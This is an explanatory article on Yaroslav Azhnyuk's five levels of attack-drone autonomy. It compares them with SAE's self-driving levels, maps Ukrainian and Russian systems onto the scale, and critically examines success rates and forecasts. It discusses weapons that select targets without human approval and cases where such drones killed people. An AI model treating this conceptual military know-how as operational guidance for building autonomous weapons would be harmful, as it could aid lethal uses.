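# Yaroslav Azhnyuk's five levels of drone autonomy

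## The five levels and the car scale behind them

Yaroslav Azhnyuk's five levels of drone autonomy rank attack drones by how much of a pilot's work their software can do. At level 1, the software steers only the last few hundred metres to a target a pilot has chosen. At level 5, a soldier gives the drone an area and a task, and it flies the whole mission, including the attack, without further instruction. Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur, took the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. His company sells this kind of drone software, so the scale also serves as its product plan.

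Azhnyuk grew up in Kyiv, studied applied mathematics there, and lived in San Francisco from 2014 to 2020 while building Petcube, a maker of cameras that let owners watch and feed their pets. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, he lobbied members of the US Congress for aid and, by his own account, helped to start Brave1, now the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster. He tells this story in Latent Space's *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones*, a podcast episode recorded on 10 April 2026 and released in May. He also says there that by 2023 he saw drones as the first weapon that a software update could improve overnight. Near the end of that year, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*, he launched two companies: The Fourth Law, which develops autonomy for drones, and Odd Systems, which makes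 thermal cameras and drones.

### Why pilots lose drones near the target

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that its pilot flies by watching its camera feed. It normally depends on two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video. Jamming, radio interference that cuts a drone's link to its pilot or its satellite navigation, can disrupt either radio link. Vlad Litnarovych writes in *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* that pilots often lose their connection to jamming in the final 500 metres of the flight.

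Terrain can also break the radio link, with no enemy involved. The link needs a fairly clear line between the drone and the ground station. A drone has that line while it flies high, but it must descend to hit a vehicle or a dugout, and then a hill, a wood or the curve of the Earth gets in the way. This limit is called the radio horizon. On a smooth Earth, the distance to the horizon in kilometres is about 3.6 times the square root of the height in metres. A drone at 100 metres stays in view of a ground-level antenna out to roughly 36 kilometres, and a drone at 5 metres out to only 8. Azhnyuk says on the podcast that many Ukrainian strikes take place at 30 to 40 kilometres, where the link may start to fail even 60 to 100 metres up, which agrees with the geometry. The pilot may see nothing for the last 20 to 60 metres of the attack.

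One remedy is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. Jamming and hills don't affect the cable, but its weight reduces how much the drone can carry, and Azhnyuk puts the practical limit at about 30 kilometres. The other remedy is to let the drone finish the flight on its own.

### One bomber mission, level by level

On the podcast, Azhnyuk listed the five levels: terminal guidance, bombing, autonomous target detection and engagement decision, autonomous navigation, and autonomous takeoff and landing. He did not say what the pilot still does at each level, so that has to be inferred from his examples and from descriptions of his company's products. A bomber drone, which drops its munition and flies home, illustrates the levels best because a one-way drone does not need level 2 or the landing half of level 5.

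With no autonomy, a pilot with a couple of months' training launches the bomber and flies it for perhaps half an hour towards a target that a reconnaissance crew has usually found. The pilot then lines up the drop, releases the munition and brings the drone back.

Terminal guidance, level 1, automates the last few seconds of the flight. The pilot still flies the drone until the target is visible on the screen, from a few hundred metres off, and then selects and marks it (the target lock). The software then steers towards the target even if the link fails. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the simpler versions to the focus tracking on an ordinary camera. In practice, level 1 is used on one-way drones, which crash into their targets. On a bomber, the same tracking would steer the drone to the target, and the pilot would still release the bomb.

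Level 2 adds automated bombing. According to Arms Monitor, a newsletter on Ukraine's arms industry, the operator of the company's bombing module designates a target and switches on the attack mode. The software then tracks the target, calculates when to release the bomb, drops it, makes the drone climb away and hands control back. A person still flies the drone out and home. The human's role is close to that at level 1, since a person has looked at a particular object and chosen to attack it.

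At level 3, the software both finds the target and decides to attack it. The pilot only brings the drone to the right area and flies it back. When one of the hosts asked whether this meant no human decision was involved, Azhnyuk answered that a human had decided at the start, as a gun crew does, and that nobody stops a shell 500 metres short of its target to ask again. The comparison works for when the decision is made, but less well for what is decided. Gunners choose the point they fire at, while the person who sends out a level 3 drone chooses an area and lets the software decide which object there is a target.

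Level 3 also combines detecting targets with attacking them, so the scale has no separate level for software that detects targets but leaves the attack to a person. The company's module for interceptors (drones that destroy other drones in the air) works this way when it outlines an incoming drone on the pilot's screen.

At level 4 the drone locates itself on a map, flies to the area and returns on its own. Jamming along the route no longer matters much, and the pilot can no longer get lost, which Azhnyuk lists among the ordinary reasons missions fail. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation can often reduce the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

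Level 5 automates takeoff and landing, the last piloting tasks left to a human. Azhnyuk calls the result full autonomy. In his example, a soldier with a smartphone tells the drone, "We are here. The bad guys are here. Go and get them." The drone takes off, finds the area, identifies and bombs a target, checks the damage, returns and lands. Without a radio link, the soldier learns what happened by watching the recording afterwards.

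Azhnyuk claims that full autonomy would make an FPV drone 10,000 times more capable. He multiplies three estimates: a hundred times as many people able to use one, ten times the success rate, and ten times the use from each drone because it comes back. These are round guesses. A tenfold rise in success is possible only where fewer than one mission in ten succeeds now, and the hundredfold gain in users depends on an army having enough drones for them.

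### How the list took shape

The company started without a numbered scale. When Azhnyuk announced it in January 2024, Mezha's *Yaroslav Azhnyuk launches The Fourth Law* (2024) reported some job openings and plans for a first product, which was an autonomy module for FPV drones. In July he told the Ukrainian technology site AIN (2024) that the underlying method was to split the pilot's mission into fragments and automate as many of them as possible. He described the fragments in terms of parcel delivery, and they included searching for the "point of delivery" and navigating back to base.

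The earliest numbered version seems to date from July 2025, when the company announced its first funding round and, according to Hubina's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025), disclosed its products publicly for the first time. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* presents the list as "five stages of autonomy", and Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results* lists the same five in identical words. Ukraine's Arms Monitor later published the roadmap in blunter language.

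| Level | Announcement, July 2025 (Startup Reporter) | Roadmap (Ukraine's Arms Monitor) | Podcast, April 2026 (Latent Space) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terminal guidance | Last-mile terminal guidance | Terminal guidance |
| 2 | Terminal guidance for bombing | Autonomous bombing guidance | Bombing |
| 3 | Target detection and engagement | Autonomous search and destroy | Autonomous target detection and engagement decision |
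| 4 | GPS-denied navigation | Full navigation in GPS-denied environments | Autonomous navigation |
| 5 | Autonomous takeoff and landing | Autonomous takeoff and landing | Autonomous takeoff and landing |

The order never changes, but two of the differences in wording affect what would count as reaching a level. "Search and destroy" suggests a drone that roams an area looking for something to attack, which requires some of the navigation that belongs to level 4. "Target detection and engagement decision" is narrower, and is the only one of the three phrasings that explicitly has the software decide. The podcast wording for level 4 is looser than the written versions. Following a pre-programmed route by satellite navigation could count as "autonomous navigation", and commercial drones have done that for years. Navigating without GPS is much harder, and it is what matters on a front where both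 sides jam satellite signals.

None of the three lists has a level 0, though full human piloting is the implied starting point. Other drone scales do include a level 0. In the scale that RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* summarises, it means that the pilot controls every movement.

### The levels for cars

SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued the car scale in 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels: no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5).

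SAE defines the car levels by which duties fall to the person and which to the system. These duties are the driving task, meaning the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking and watching the road, and the fallback, meaning the response when the automation fails or meets conditions it cannot handle. At levels 1 and 2 the person is still driving and must supervise throughout, even with their feet off the pedals, according to SAE's chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). At level 3 the system drives, but the person must retake control when prompted. Open Road Law Blog (2021) distinguishes level 4 from level 3 by the fact that the system never needs the person to take over. A level 4 car can do this only in certain places or conditions, a limit that level 5 removes.

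SAE goes by the role that the design assigns to a person, whatever that person actually does. It still counts someone as the driver if they stop watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on.

Azhnyuk told the podcast hosts that self-driving levels had inspired his own, but that the two do not map directly onto each other. They differ more than that remark suggests, because SAE's levels divide responsibility for a single task between a person and a machine, while Azhnyuk's are different tasks, in roughly the order his company means to automate them. SAE rates whichever feature is engaged at a given moment, so a level 1 drone, which has terminal guidance, would rate as 0 for most of its flight. For the final seconds, with the link gone, the software flies alone and nobody can take over. In a car, that would be the role of a level 4 system, provided the system could also abandon the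 task safely, which a drone diving at a target can hardly do.

The top of Azhnyuk's scale differs too. Drone Industry Insights' *The 5 Levels of Drone Autonomy*, a civilian scale closer to SAE's, says that automatic takeoff and landing make a drone easier to handle but not more autonomous. Azhnyuk completes his scale with them because without them a soldier still needs piloting skills. No SAE level has an equivalent of the engagement decision.

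The hosts tested the analogy on Waymo, the American robotaxi company. One of them suggested that its cars must be level 5, since a passenger only names a destination. Azhnyuk placed them at level 4 because a remote operator takes over when a car gets into trouble. Level 4 is a reasonable classification, but SAE's definitions do not support his reason for it. They separate remote driving from remote assistance, and SAE International (2021) illustrates the difference with a driverless vehicle that needs help with a passing manoeuvre. The vehicle is level 3 if a remote person drives it through the manoeuvre, and level 4 if the person sends instructions that the vehicle carries out itself. An operator who took over the driving would therefore move Waymo down to level 3. An operator who only advised would not affect the level, since remote assistance includes neither the driving nor the fallback,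 according to a definition that BSI (2023), the British standards body, adapted from SAE's. Waymo's cars fall short of level 5 because they can drive only in certain places. Azhnyuk observes later in the conversation that Waymo runs in San Francisco and "some other places".

### Eight dimensions, and where swarms belong

SAE builds operating conditions into its top two levels. Azhnyuk's levels leave them out, along with much else, and he makes up for it with a second classification, the "eight dimensions" of the autonomous battlefield:

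1. Level of autonomy, the five-step scale itself.
2. Platform: a quadcopter, a fixed-wing drone, a missile, a ground or sea vehicle, even an artillery shell.
3. Domain: where the weapon operates from and where its target is, such as ground to ground or ground to air.
4. "Higher levels of autonomy": swarms, drone carriers and drone nests.
5. Environment: day or night, season and weather, the kind of target, and whether it is hiding in a forest or among buildings.
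6. Command and control: how an army coordinates tens of thousands of drones and collects their data.
7. Infrastructure: simulation, data-collection tools, security and the means of deployment.
8. Distribution: whether there are 100 of these systems in the field or 100,000.

The dimensions can be combined, as in Azhnyuk's example of a fixed-wing drone with level 3 autonomy that works from land against targets in the air as part of a swarm. It is therefore hard to judge from the level alone how difficult the engineering was. Terminal guidance against a parked truck is at the same level as terminal guidance against a drone in flight, though the two are quite different problems. Ukraine's Arms Monitor cites his view that control is the most difficult part of guiding an interceptor, more so than detecting and tracking the target, and that it gets harder as speeds rise.

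A swarm, a group of drones that coordinate without a pilot for each, belongs to Azhnyuk's fourth dimension and is not one of the five levels. Levels and dimensions are easy to confuse because Azhnyuk labels the fourth dimension "higher levels of autonomy", and he called some of the dimensions levels while listing them, until a host corrected him. Litnarovych's summary of the July 2025 announcement groups swarming with takeoff and landing at the end of the five-stage roadmap. The announcement itself, as reported by Startup Reporter, puts swarms, nests and carriers among "second-order products" that become possible once all five stages are complete.

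The podcast version is less strict about the sequence, since a level 3 drone can already be part of a swarm. The company told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that people overuse the word "swarm", often for basic coordination between drones, and that a real swarm needs communications that can survive jamming. There is no official level 6. A podcast host came up with the term for an AI that commands the whole battlefield, and Azhnyuk used it only as the host's term.

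## Where Ukrainian drones stand on the scale today

Most Ukrainian drones with AI on board are at level 1, where the pilot chooses the target and the software flies the last stretch. The Fourth Law also sells a level 2 module for bombers, and other companies' drones perform some of the functions of levels 3 to 5. Ukrainian drones have reportedly chosen their own targets in a battlefield test, but no published evidence establishes that they do so routinely.

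### TFL-1 and the last 500 metres

The Fourth Law's level 1 product, TFL-1, is a module that manufacturers add to their own drones. It takes over about 500 metres from the target, once the pilot has locked onto it. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, if jamming cuts off the pilot earlier in the flight, a cruise mode keeps the drone on its existing course until the pilot regains control. Holding a course this way falls well short of level 4.

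The company builds the module into its own FPV drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which sells for about $480 and flies up to 30 kilometres. Other manufacturers use it too. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) reported that TAF Industries' Kolibri 10 Advance, which carries TFL-1, received official approval in July 2026. More than 70 Ukrainian military units use the company's guidance systems in combat, according to Stanislavova's *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* (2026).

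NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (October 2026) describes a test of the Lupynis in a field outside Kyiv. An employee drove a car along a dirt road while the pilot flew the drone by hand. The pilot selected the car, and a red flash showed that the software had locked on. He let go of the control stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. The test shows how little the pilot does after the target lock. However, it was a single flight that the company staged for a visitor, and NPR mentions no jamming, so the test does not show how often the module works in combat.

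Level 1 software varies widely in quality. A simple tracker follows the group of pixels that the pilot marked. But a vehicle looks ten times as wide from 50 metres as from 500, so those pixels soon stop matching the camera image, and a shadow or a line of trees can change the image even faster. The tracker may then drift off the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

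Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent in July 2025 that TFL-1 instead recognises a particular vehicle, tracks its boundaries and flies at its centre. That autumn he told the newspaper that his software could hold a target through shadows or tree cover. Both kinds of tracker are level 1, because a pilot picks the target and the software only steers. A commander who knows only a drone's level therefore can't tell whether it will lose a truck that drives into the shade.

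The distance a drone can fly autonomously also varies. Early versions of Underdog, a level 1 module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, could fly the last 400 metres alone, and by summer 2025 the company had extended this to 2,000 metres (DroneXL, 2026, summarising a New York Times investigation by C. J. Chivers).

### Bombers and interceptors

The company launched TFL-2, its level 2 module, in 2025. TFL-2 automates the bomb drop, accounting for speed, wind and altitude when it times the release. Ukraine's Arms Monitor calls it operational but doesn't give its hit rate or the number in service. Nearly all the published performance figures are for TFL-1.

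The company's anti-Shahed module is harder to place on the scale. Russia launches Shaheds, Iranian-designed long-range attack drones, at Ukrainian cities by the hundreds, and Ukraine sends up interceptors to destroy them. The module searches the interceptor's thermal camera feed for objects whose heat, speed and path match a Shahed's, and outlines each one in green on the pilot's screen. The pilot flies by hand throughout and decides when and from which direction to attack. The module detects targets at between 50 metres and a kilometre, depending on the weather. It costs about $300, or $800 with a camera.

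Since the pilot decides whether to engage, an interceptor with this module has only half of level 3. It has none of level 1, because the module never steers the drone. The developers told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that they were working on both autonomous guidance and automated attack decisions.

They also claim a recognition accuracy of around 80%. This doesn't measure how many Shaheds the interceptors bring down, because a pilot can still miss a target the software has outlined correctly.

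### What the success figures measure

The most specific evidence for TFL-1 comes from one Ukrainian serviceman, call sign Grom, whose results Azhnyuk reported on the Latent Space podcast. With terminal guidance alone, Grom's mission success rate rose from 20% to 71%. His kill zone, the strip along the front where a drone is almost certain to destroy any enemy who enters, deepened from 3 kilometres to 10. In autumn 2025 Azhnyuk had told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's success rate rose from 20% to 80%, a result the newspaper described as preliminary. He may have been talking about the same unit both times.

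The company's general claim is more cautious. In July 2025, Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) reported that the module made missions two to five times more successful and added 10 to 20% to a drone's cost. By December 2026, according to Stanislavova, the company was claiming only a two- to fourfold improvement and an added cost of about 10%. Grom's improvement of about three and a half times is near the top of that range. Ukraine's Arms Monitor also gives a hit rate of around 80% for the Lupynis in combat, but doesn't say who counted the hits.

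"Success" can mean several things. When the podcast hosts asked, Azhnyuk said that a drone may damage its target or destroy it, and that a lone infantryman, a dugout, a vehicle and a radio antenna are different kinds of target. A drone can also hit without exploding, which would presumably count as a hit but not as a successful mission. He didn't say which of these outcomes Grom had counted. Crews usually confirm a strike with a reconnaissance drone, and may send a second FPV drone if none is available.

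It matters just as much which flights Grom's figures count. Azhnyuk listed the ways a mission fails: jamming of the control link or the video, the radio horizon, a mechanical fault, a pilot who gets lost. Terminal guidance can prevent only the failures that happen after the target lock. If the figures cover every launch and nothing else changed, at least 51 of every 80 earlier failures must have happened after the lock or in jamming that the cruise mode could carry the drone through. That is possible on a heavily jammed front. But a rate that covers only the flights in which the pilot achieved a lock would be much higher than one that covers every launch. Azhnyuk also gave no number of flights, and ten successes in only 14 missions would come to 71%.

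None of the published figures comes from a fair test, in which one unit would fly drones with and without the module in the same weeks, against the same kinds of target, assign the drones at random and count every launch. Grom's figures compare results before and after his unit began using the module, and in the meantime the pilots may have gained experience, the jamming may have changed, or the crew may have saved the better drones for easier targets. It would also help to know how the module compares with a fibre-optic cable, the other remedy for a lost link. When a podcast host asked Azhnyuk how much of the damage each kind of drone does, he said he knew but would not disclose it.

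Other accounts support the direction of the claim more than its size. CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation, in which it includes the final approach, raised success from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, so some of those numbers may also have come from sellers. A frontline pilot told Reuters (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025) that his crew could not have hit a target 20 kilometres away, apparently a tank, without AI guidance. But the Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and in May 2025 still called the technology "raw". He said it struggled with moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, the distance at which TFL-1 is supposed to take over.

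The economic case for the module holds despite most of this doubt. Azhnyuk estimates that a plain FPV drone costs roughly $400, and in 2025 the module cost about $70. At a 20% success rate without the module, each success costs $2,000 in drones. With the module, each success costs about $660 at a 71% success rate and about $1,175 at 40%, the bottom of the company's range. The module would pay for itself if it raised the success rate from 20% to 23.5%.

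### Systems from other makers

The Bumblebee is a small quadcopter from a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. His drone business has used several names, including Swift Beat and Perennial Autonomy. In *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, Rozouvan (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that the software identifies possible targets and a human operator chooses among them. The source says the company deliberately built it "to not be fully autonomous". Once the operator has chosen, the drone can complete the attack alone, so it combines level 1 with the detection half of level 3. DroneXL reports that the company claims direct hits in over 70% of attacks in its sales pamphlet.

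Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, which flies Bumblebees, describes them less cautiously. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports the brigade as saying that the drone can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. The two accounts agree if "without a pilot" refers to the flight after a person has chosen the target, but conflict if it means that the drone can also choose the target.

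Level 1 has spread beyond short-range quadcopters. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, July 2026) describes fixed-wing drones with AI terminal guidance, including Swift Beat's Hornet, that began relentlessly attacking Russian supply convoys far behind the front in spring 2026. They have the same level of autonomy as a Lupynis but threaten a zone about 150 miles deep.

Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets one pilot launch dozens of quadcopters, which fly themselves to a waiting area and hover there until someone orders an attack. It thus automates parts of levels 4 and 5, but people still choose the targets.

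The boldest claims concern X-Drone, a Ukrainian company whose founder spoke to the New York Times anonymously. DroneXL reports that the company has delivered more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. Its software helps drones reach distant places such as seaports, then identifies and attacks warships, fuel tanks or parked aircraft.

| System | What the software does | What a person does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
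| TFL-1 | Flies roughly the last 500 metres | Flies to the target and locks it | 1 |
| Underdog | Flies up to the last 2,000 metres | Flies to the target and locks it | 1 |
| Hornet | Steers the final attack | Oversees the attack while the link lasts | 1 |
| TFL-2 | Times and carries out the bomb drop | Picks the target, flies out and back | 2 |
| Anti-Shahed module | Detects and outlines targets | Flies, decides and attacks | Half of 3 |
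| Bumblebee | Highlights targets, flies the final attack | Chooses the target | 1 and half of 3 |
| Pasika | Launches, navigates and hovers | Orders the attack | Parts of 4 and 5 |
| X-Drone's long-range software | Helps navigate, then identifies and attacks targets | Sends the drone to an area; further role unclear | Possibly 3, with part of 4 |

### Drones that choose their own targets

In April 2026, Azhnyuk told Latent Space that full autonomy "is happening as we speak". In 2025, CSIS had concluded that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield and that people still made the engagement decisions. It used the US military's definition of autonomy, which is pursuing a goal with little or no supervision in unpredictable conditions. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Ukraine nor Russia was using AI drones at scale, and that drones able to lock onto a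 target still needed a person to identify it.

The finding about scale is now out of date for level 1. CSIS reported a purchase of 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. By January 2026, NORDA and X-Drone alone had supplied more than 80,000 modules and weapons, according to DroneXL, and Schmidt's company has sent tens of thousands of Bumblebees. These quantities are far larger than a trial would need, though still a small part of a fleet that grows by millions of drones a year.

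The finding about who chooses the target has held up better. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (September 2026) reported that AI could navigate and recognise targets but could not yet fully replace the operator. The head of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that humans select the targets, and Stanislavova described the company's products the same way in December. Azhnyuk's remark may be true of development work or trials, but not of the drones his company is known to have in regular combat use.

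In June 2026 New Scientist reported that a Ukrainian drone manufacturer had confirmed a battlefield test from about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the testers sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and the drones killed two Russian soldiers. The test meets the definition of level 3 because no person approved the individual targets, although an order to attack everything leaves the software little to decide. Small Wars Journal calls the test a one-off. Komersant Ukrainian, which names the developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi as a source for the story, cites experts who say such technology is not yet widely used.

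Some systems in service come close to level 3. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Ukraine routinely uses small swarms in which a person marks the area to attack, one drone maps the route, and two armed drones determine which will strike and when. But the mission is directed at a Russian position, so the software may be deciding only how to attack a target that people have already found. X-Drone's drones have a stronger claim to level 3. They meet it if they search a port and select a warship on their own, but they may equally be looking for one ship that a planner chose in advance. The company has also developed quadcopters that can attack soldiers with or without a human in the loop, but Chivers could not establish whether anyone has used them without one.

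In the clearest recent case, a Russian drone heading for propane tanks at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia struck a wall and exploded on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) relays the New York Times's finding that AI alone was guiding the drone, and experts' view that the system was experimental. Ukrainian investigators recovered readable target-recognition software from the wreckage, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). Russia may have been trying such weapons since at least May 2025, when the Institute for the Study of War cited a Ukrainian expert's report that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in test groups of two to six, that selected targets without an operator's approval.

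Autonomous navigation, the task of level 4, has reached regular use more easily than autonomous target selection. By summer 2025, technicians from Vermeer, an American company, were fitting Ukrainian long-range drones with a system that works out the drone's position from camera images, without GPS. Such a drone can fly deep into Russia to a target that planners chose before launch, so it can perform the task of level 4 without performing that of level 3.

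## How fast drones will climb the scale

Azhnyuk expected demonstrations of full autonomy by the end of 2025 and terminal guidance on most frontline drones by mid-2026. Both dates have passed, and both forecasts look too optimistic. His company's longer-range forecasts are more cautious and close to those of the analysts who doubt him.

### The case for the climb

The first argument for more autonomy is jamming. If a drone can fly its mission without a radio link, an enemy transmitter or a hill can't end the mission by blocking the signal. Drones that automate only part of the flight are still vulnerable during the rest of it. Yuriy Humenchuk, who heads the Ukrainian defence company Trident Group, told 24 Канал in June 2026 that most Ukrainian medium-range drones still flew on a digital link to an operator, and that Russia had footage of its jammers forcing some of them down.

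Autonomy would also remove most of the training that pilots need, which now takes a couple of months. Azhnyuk told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that a fully autonomous drone "will be like a grenade" because any soldier with basic skills could use one. He also said on the Latent Space podcast that software doesn't panic and run when a shell lands nearby.

The largest promised gain is a reduced need for pilots. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, but if one person could direct a hundred drones, the number of drones would matter more than the number of pilots. Ukraine could then make up for its shortage of soldiers by building more drones, which is faster than recruiting. But this helps whichever side builds more. By Azhnyuk's account, Ukraine built about 4 million FPV drones in 2025 and publicly aimed for 7 million in 2026. He puts Russia's output only about 20% below Ukraine's and warns that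 China could make 4 billion such drones.

### Forecasts with a date

| Forecast | Who and when | Due | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Singular demos" of full autonomy | Azhnyuk, July 2025 | End of 2025 | No known public demonstration by his company |
| Terminal guidance on most frontline drones | Azhnyuk, September 2025 | March to June 2026 | Probably missed |
| Autonomous systems could alter the course of the war | Azhnyuk, March 2026 | March 2027 | Not yet due |
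| AI will not replace drone operators | The Fourth Law, around the end of 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | Correct so far |
| Autonomy may perform some standard missions alone | The Fourth Law, around the end of 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |

In July 2025, Azhnyuk forecast only isolated demonstrations, and didn't say whose. The Kyiv Independent's headline went further, saying his company's drones could work on their own by the end of the year. If the company staged a demonstration in 2025, it seems not to have publicised it. Around the end of that year, Ukraine's Arms Monitor still described autonomous takeoff, navigation without GPS and automated engagement as longer-term aims. When Azhnyuk said in April 2026 that full autonomy was already happening, he gave no example.

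Another Ukrainian drone maker, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, may have reached full autonomy before Azhnyuk made his forecast, in the battlefield test near Bakhmut in about 2024. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes him as saying that the team only had to launch the drones to know that "everything will be dead" where it had sent them. Whether this was full autonomy in Azhnyuk's sense depends on whether the drones also took off and found the area by themselves, which Kokhanovskyi's account leaves unclear.

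In September 2025, Azhnyuk expected most frontline drones to have systems similar to TFL-1 within six to nine months, or between mid-March and mid-June 2026, according to Hubina (2025) in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*. There were good reasons to believe this forecast. Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest FPV manufacturers, was starting mass production of a drone with TFL-1 built in. It cost $448, only slightly more than an ordinary FPV drone, according to Litnarovych in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*. Units would also earn extra reward points, which they could spend on equipment, for each confirmed strike with the module.

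Just before that period began, the share still appeared to be below half. In *Ukraine's autonomous weapons makers push for industrial scale*, Luke Smith (2026) reported a talk in which a Ukrainian officer, Major Maksym Gromov, said that putting terminal guidance on even half the drones Ukraine buys would transform the battlefield. No direct count for June or later seems to have been published, but the share probably did not reach half, because that would require equipping about 290,000 of the 7 million drones bought each year every month. The Fourth Law designed TFL-1 for production on that scale, and the number of military units using the company's systems rose from more than 30 to more than 70 in about a year. Yet in December 2026, according to Stanislavova, the company still could not make enough guidance systems to meet demand.

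Many units also chose the other remedy for jamming, fibre-optic cable. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. A fibre-optic drone can carry terminal guidance as well, but the cable removes the main reason to buy that guidance. Azhnyuk said on the podcast that demand from AI data centres had raised the price of cable from about $4 to $32 a kilometre in early 2026. Twenty kilometres then cost $640, against about $70 for a TFL-1 module in 2025. Unless the price had fallen sharply by September, the National Guard was paying far more for a link that lets the pilot see and steer until impact.

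The company's forecast about operators has held up better. It told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that over the next two to three years AI would reduce pilots' workload but not replace them. Nearly a year later, УНН reported that AI still could not fully replace the operator. The Fourth Law also runs a training school for soldiers and recommends that armies invest in both autonomy and trained operators.

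### Ten thousand times

Azhnyuk expects full autonomy to bring a 10,000-fold gain in value, from a hundred times as many users, ten times the success rate and ten times the use of each drone. In October 2026 he told NPR that superior capability of this kind "can make you 10,000 times more effective".

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a unit that starts above 10% cannot achieve the tenfold rise. A unit that starts at 20% can improve at most fivefold, and one that starts at 71% only 1.4-fold.

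Azhnyuk's own example is a serviceman called Grom, whose hit rate he says rose from 20% to 71%. Grom is almost certainly Major Gromov, who reported the same hit rate and the same growth in his kill zone. Gromov also gave the counts behind the rate, which Azhnyuk had left out on the podcast. In five months his unit launched 608 Lupynis drones and hit with 436 of them, including 284 hits on moving vehicles and people. The 71% therefore covers every launch, and with that many flights luck could have shifted it by only a few points. However, the unit did its own counting, and Gromov was speaking at an event that Azhnyuk's companies organised. There is still no flight count for the earlier 20%.

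If both rates are right, terminal guidance alone has already given this unit a 3.6-fold improvement, and the most it could gain is fivefold. All the higher levels together could multiply that improvement by at most 1.4. A tenfold gain is still possible on missions that pilots hardly ever complete, such as attacks far beyond the radio horizon. Azhnyuk's example was a bomber, but he gave no success rate for bombers with human pilots.

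The tenfold gain in use comes from the drone returning to base. To average ten flights, a drone must have a one-in-ten chance of being lost on each flight, assuming the chance stays the same. Most of the gain comes from choosing a bomber over a one-way drone, and human pilots already fly bombers home. Autonomy adds to it only by saving drones that a pilot would have lost on the way, for instance to jamming.

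Unlike the other gains, the hundredfold gain in users measures how many people could fly a drone, not what the drones achieve. If today's pilots used all 7 million drones in Ukraine's 2026 production target, a hundred times as many users flying equally often would need 700 million one-way drones a year, or 70 million if each drone flew ten missions. Easier use would still greatly help an army short of pilots, but the gain in users can't be multiplied with the other gains, because more users don't increase the supply of drones.

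If we leave out the users, we can compare individual drones. A one-way drone with a 20% success rate averages 0.2 successful attacks. An autonomous bomber that never failed and made ten flights would achieve ten, or 50 times as many. That is 14 times as many as a one-way drone with terminal guidance, which succeeds 71% of the time. Either would be a remarkable improvement, but Azhnyuk's figure of 10,000 times is 200 times the larger one. He also rates today's FPV drone at roughly a thousand times the capability of an artillery shell, so his two estimates together imply that one autonomous drone would be roughly ten million times as capable as a shell.

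### Rare cases and millions of drones

Azhnyuk was more cautious when the podcast turned to self-driving cars. He said developers had been promising them since about 2007, and Elon Musk had repeatedly said since 2014 that they were a year away. Yet in April 2026 Azhnyuk still considered Waymo's robotaxis imperfect. He attributes this to the long tail of rare situations, which together are too common to ignore. He expects a similar problem with fully autonomous drones, and says that more complex behaviour can go wrong in more ways.

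Terminal guidance involves fairly few unusual cases, because a pilot has already found the target and only the last stretch remains. Even so, Azhnyuk jokes that some 200 Ukrainian companies are working on it and only his has solved it, though he also praises Eric Schmidt's company. A level 3 drone has to handle everything in its area that might look like a target, and a level 4 drone has to handle every landscape on the way, in snow, smoke or darkness.

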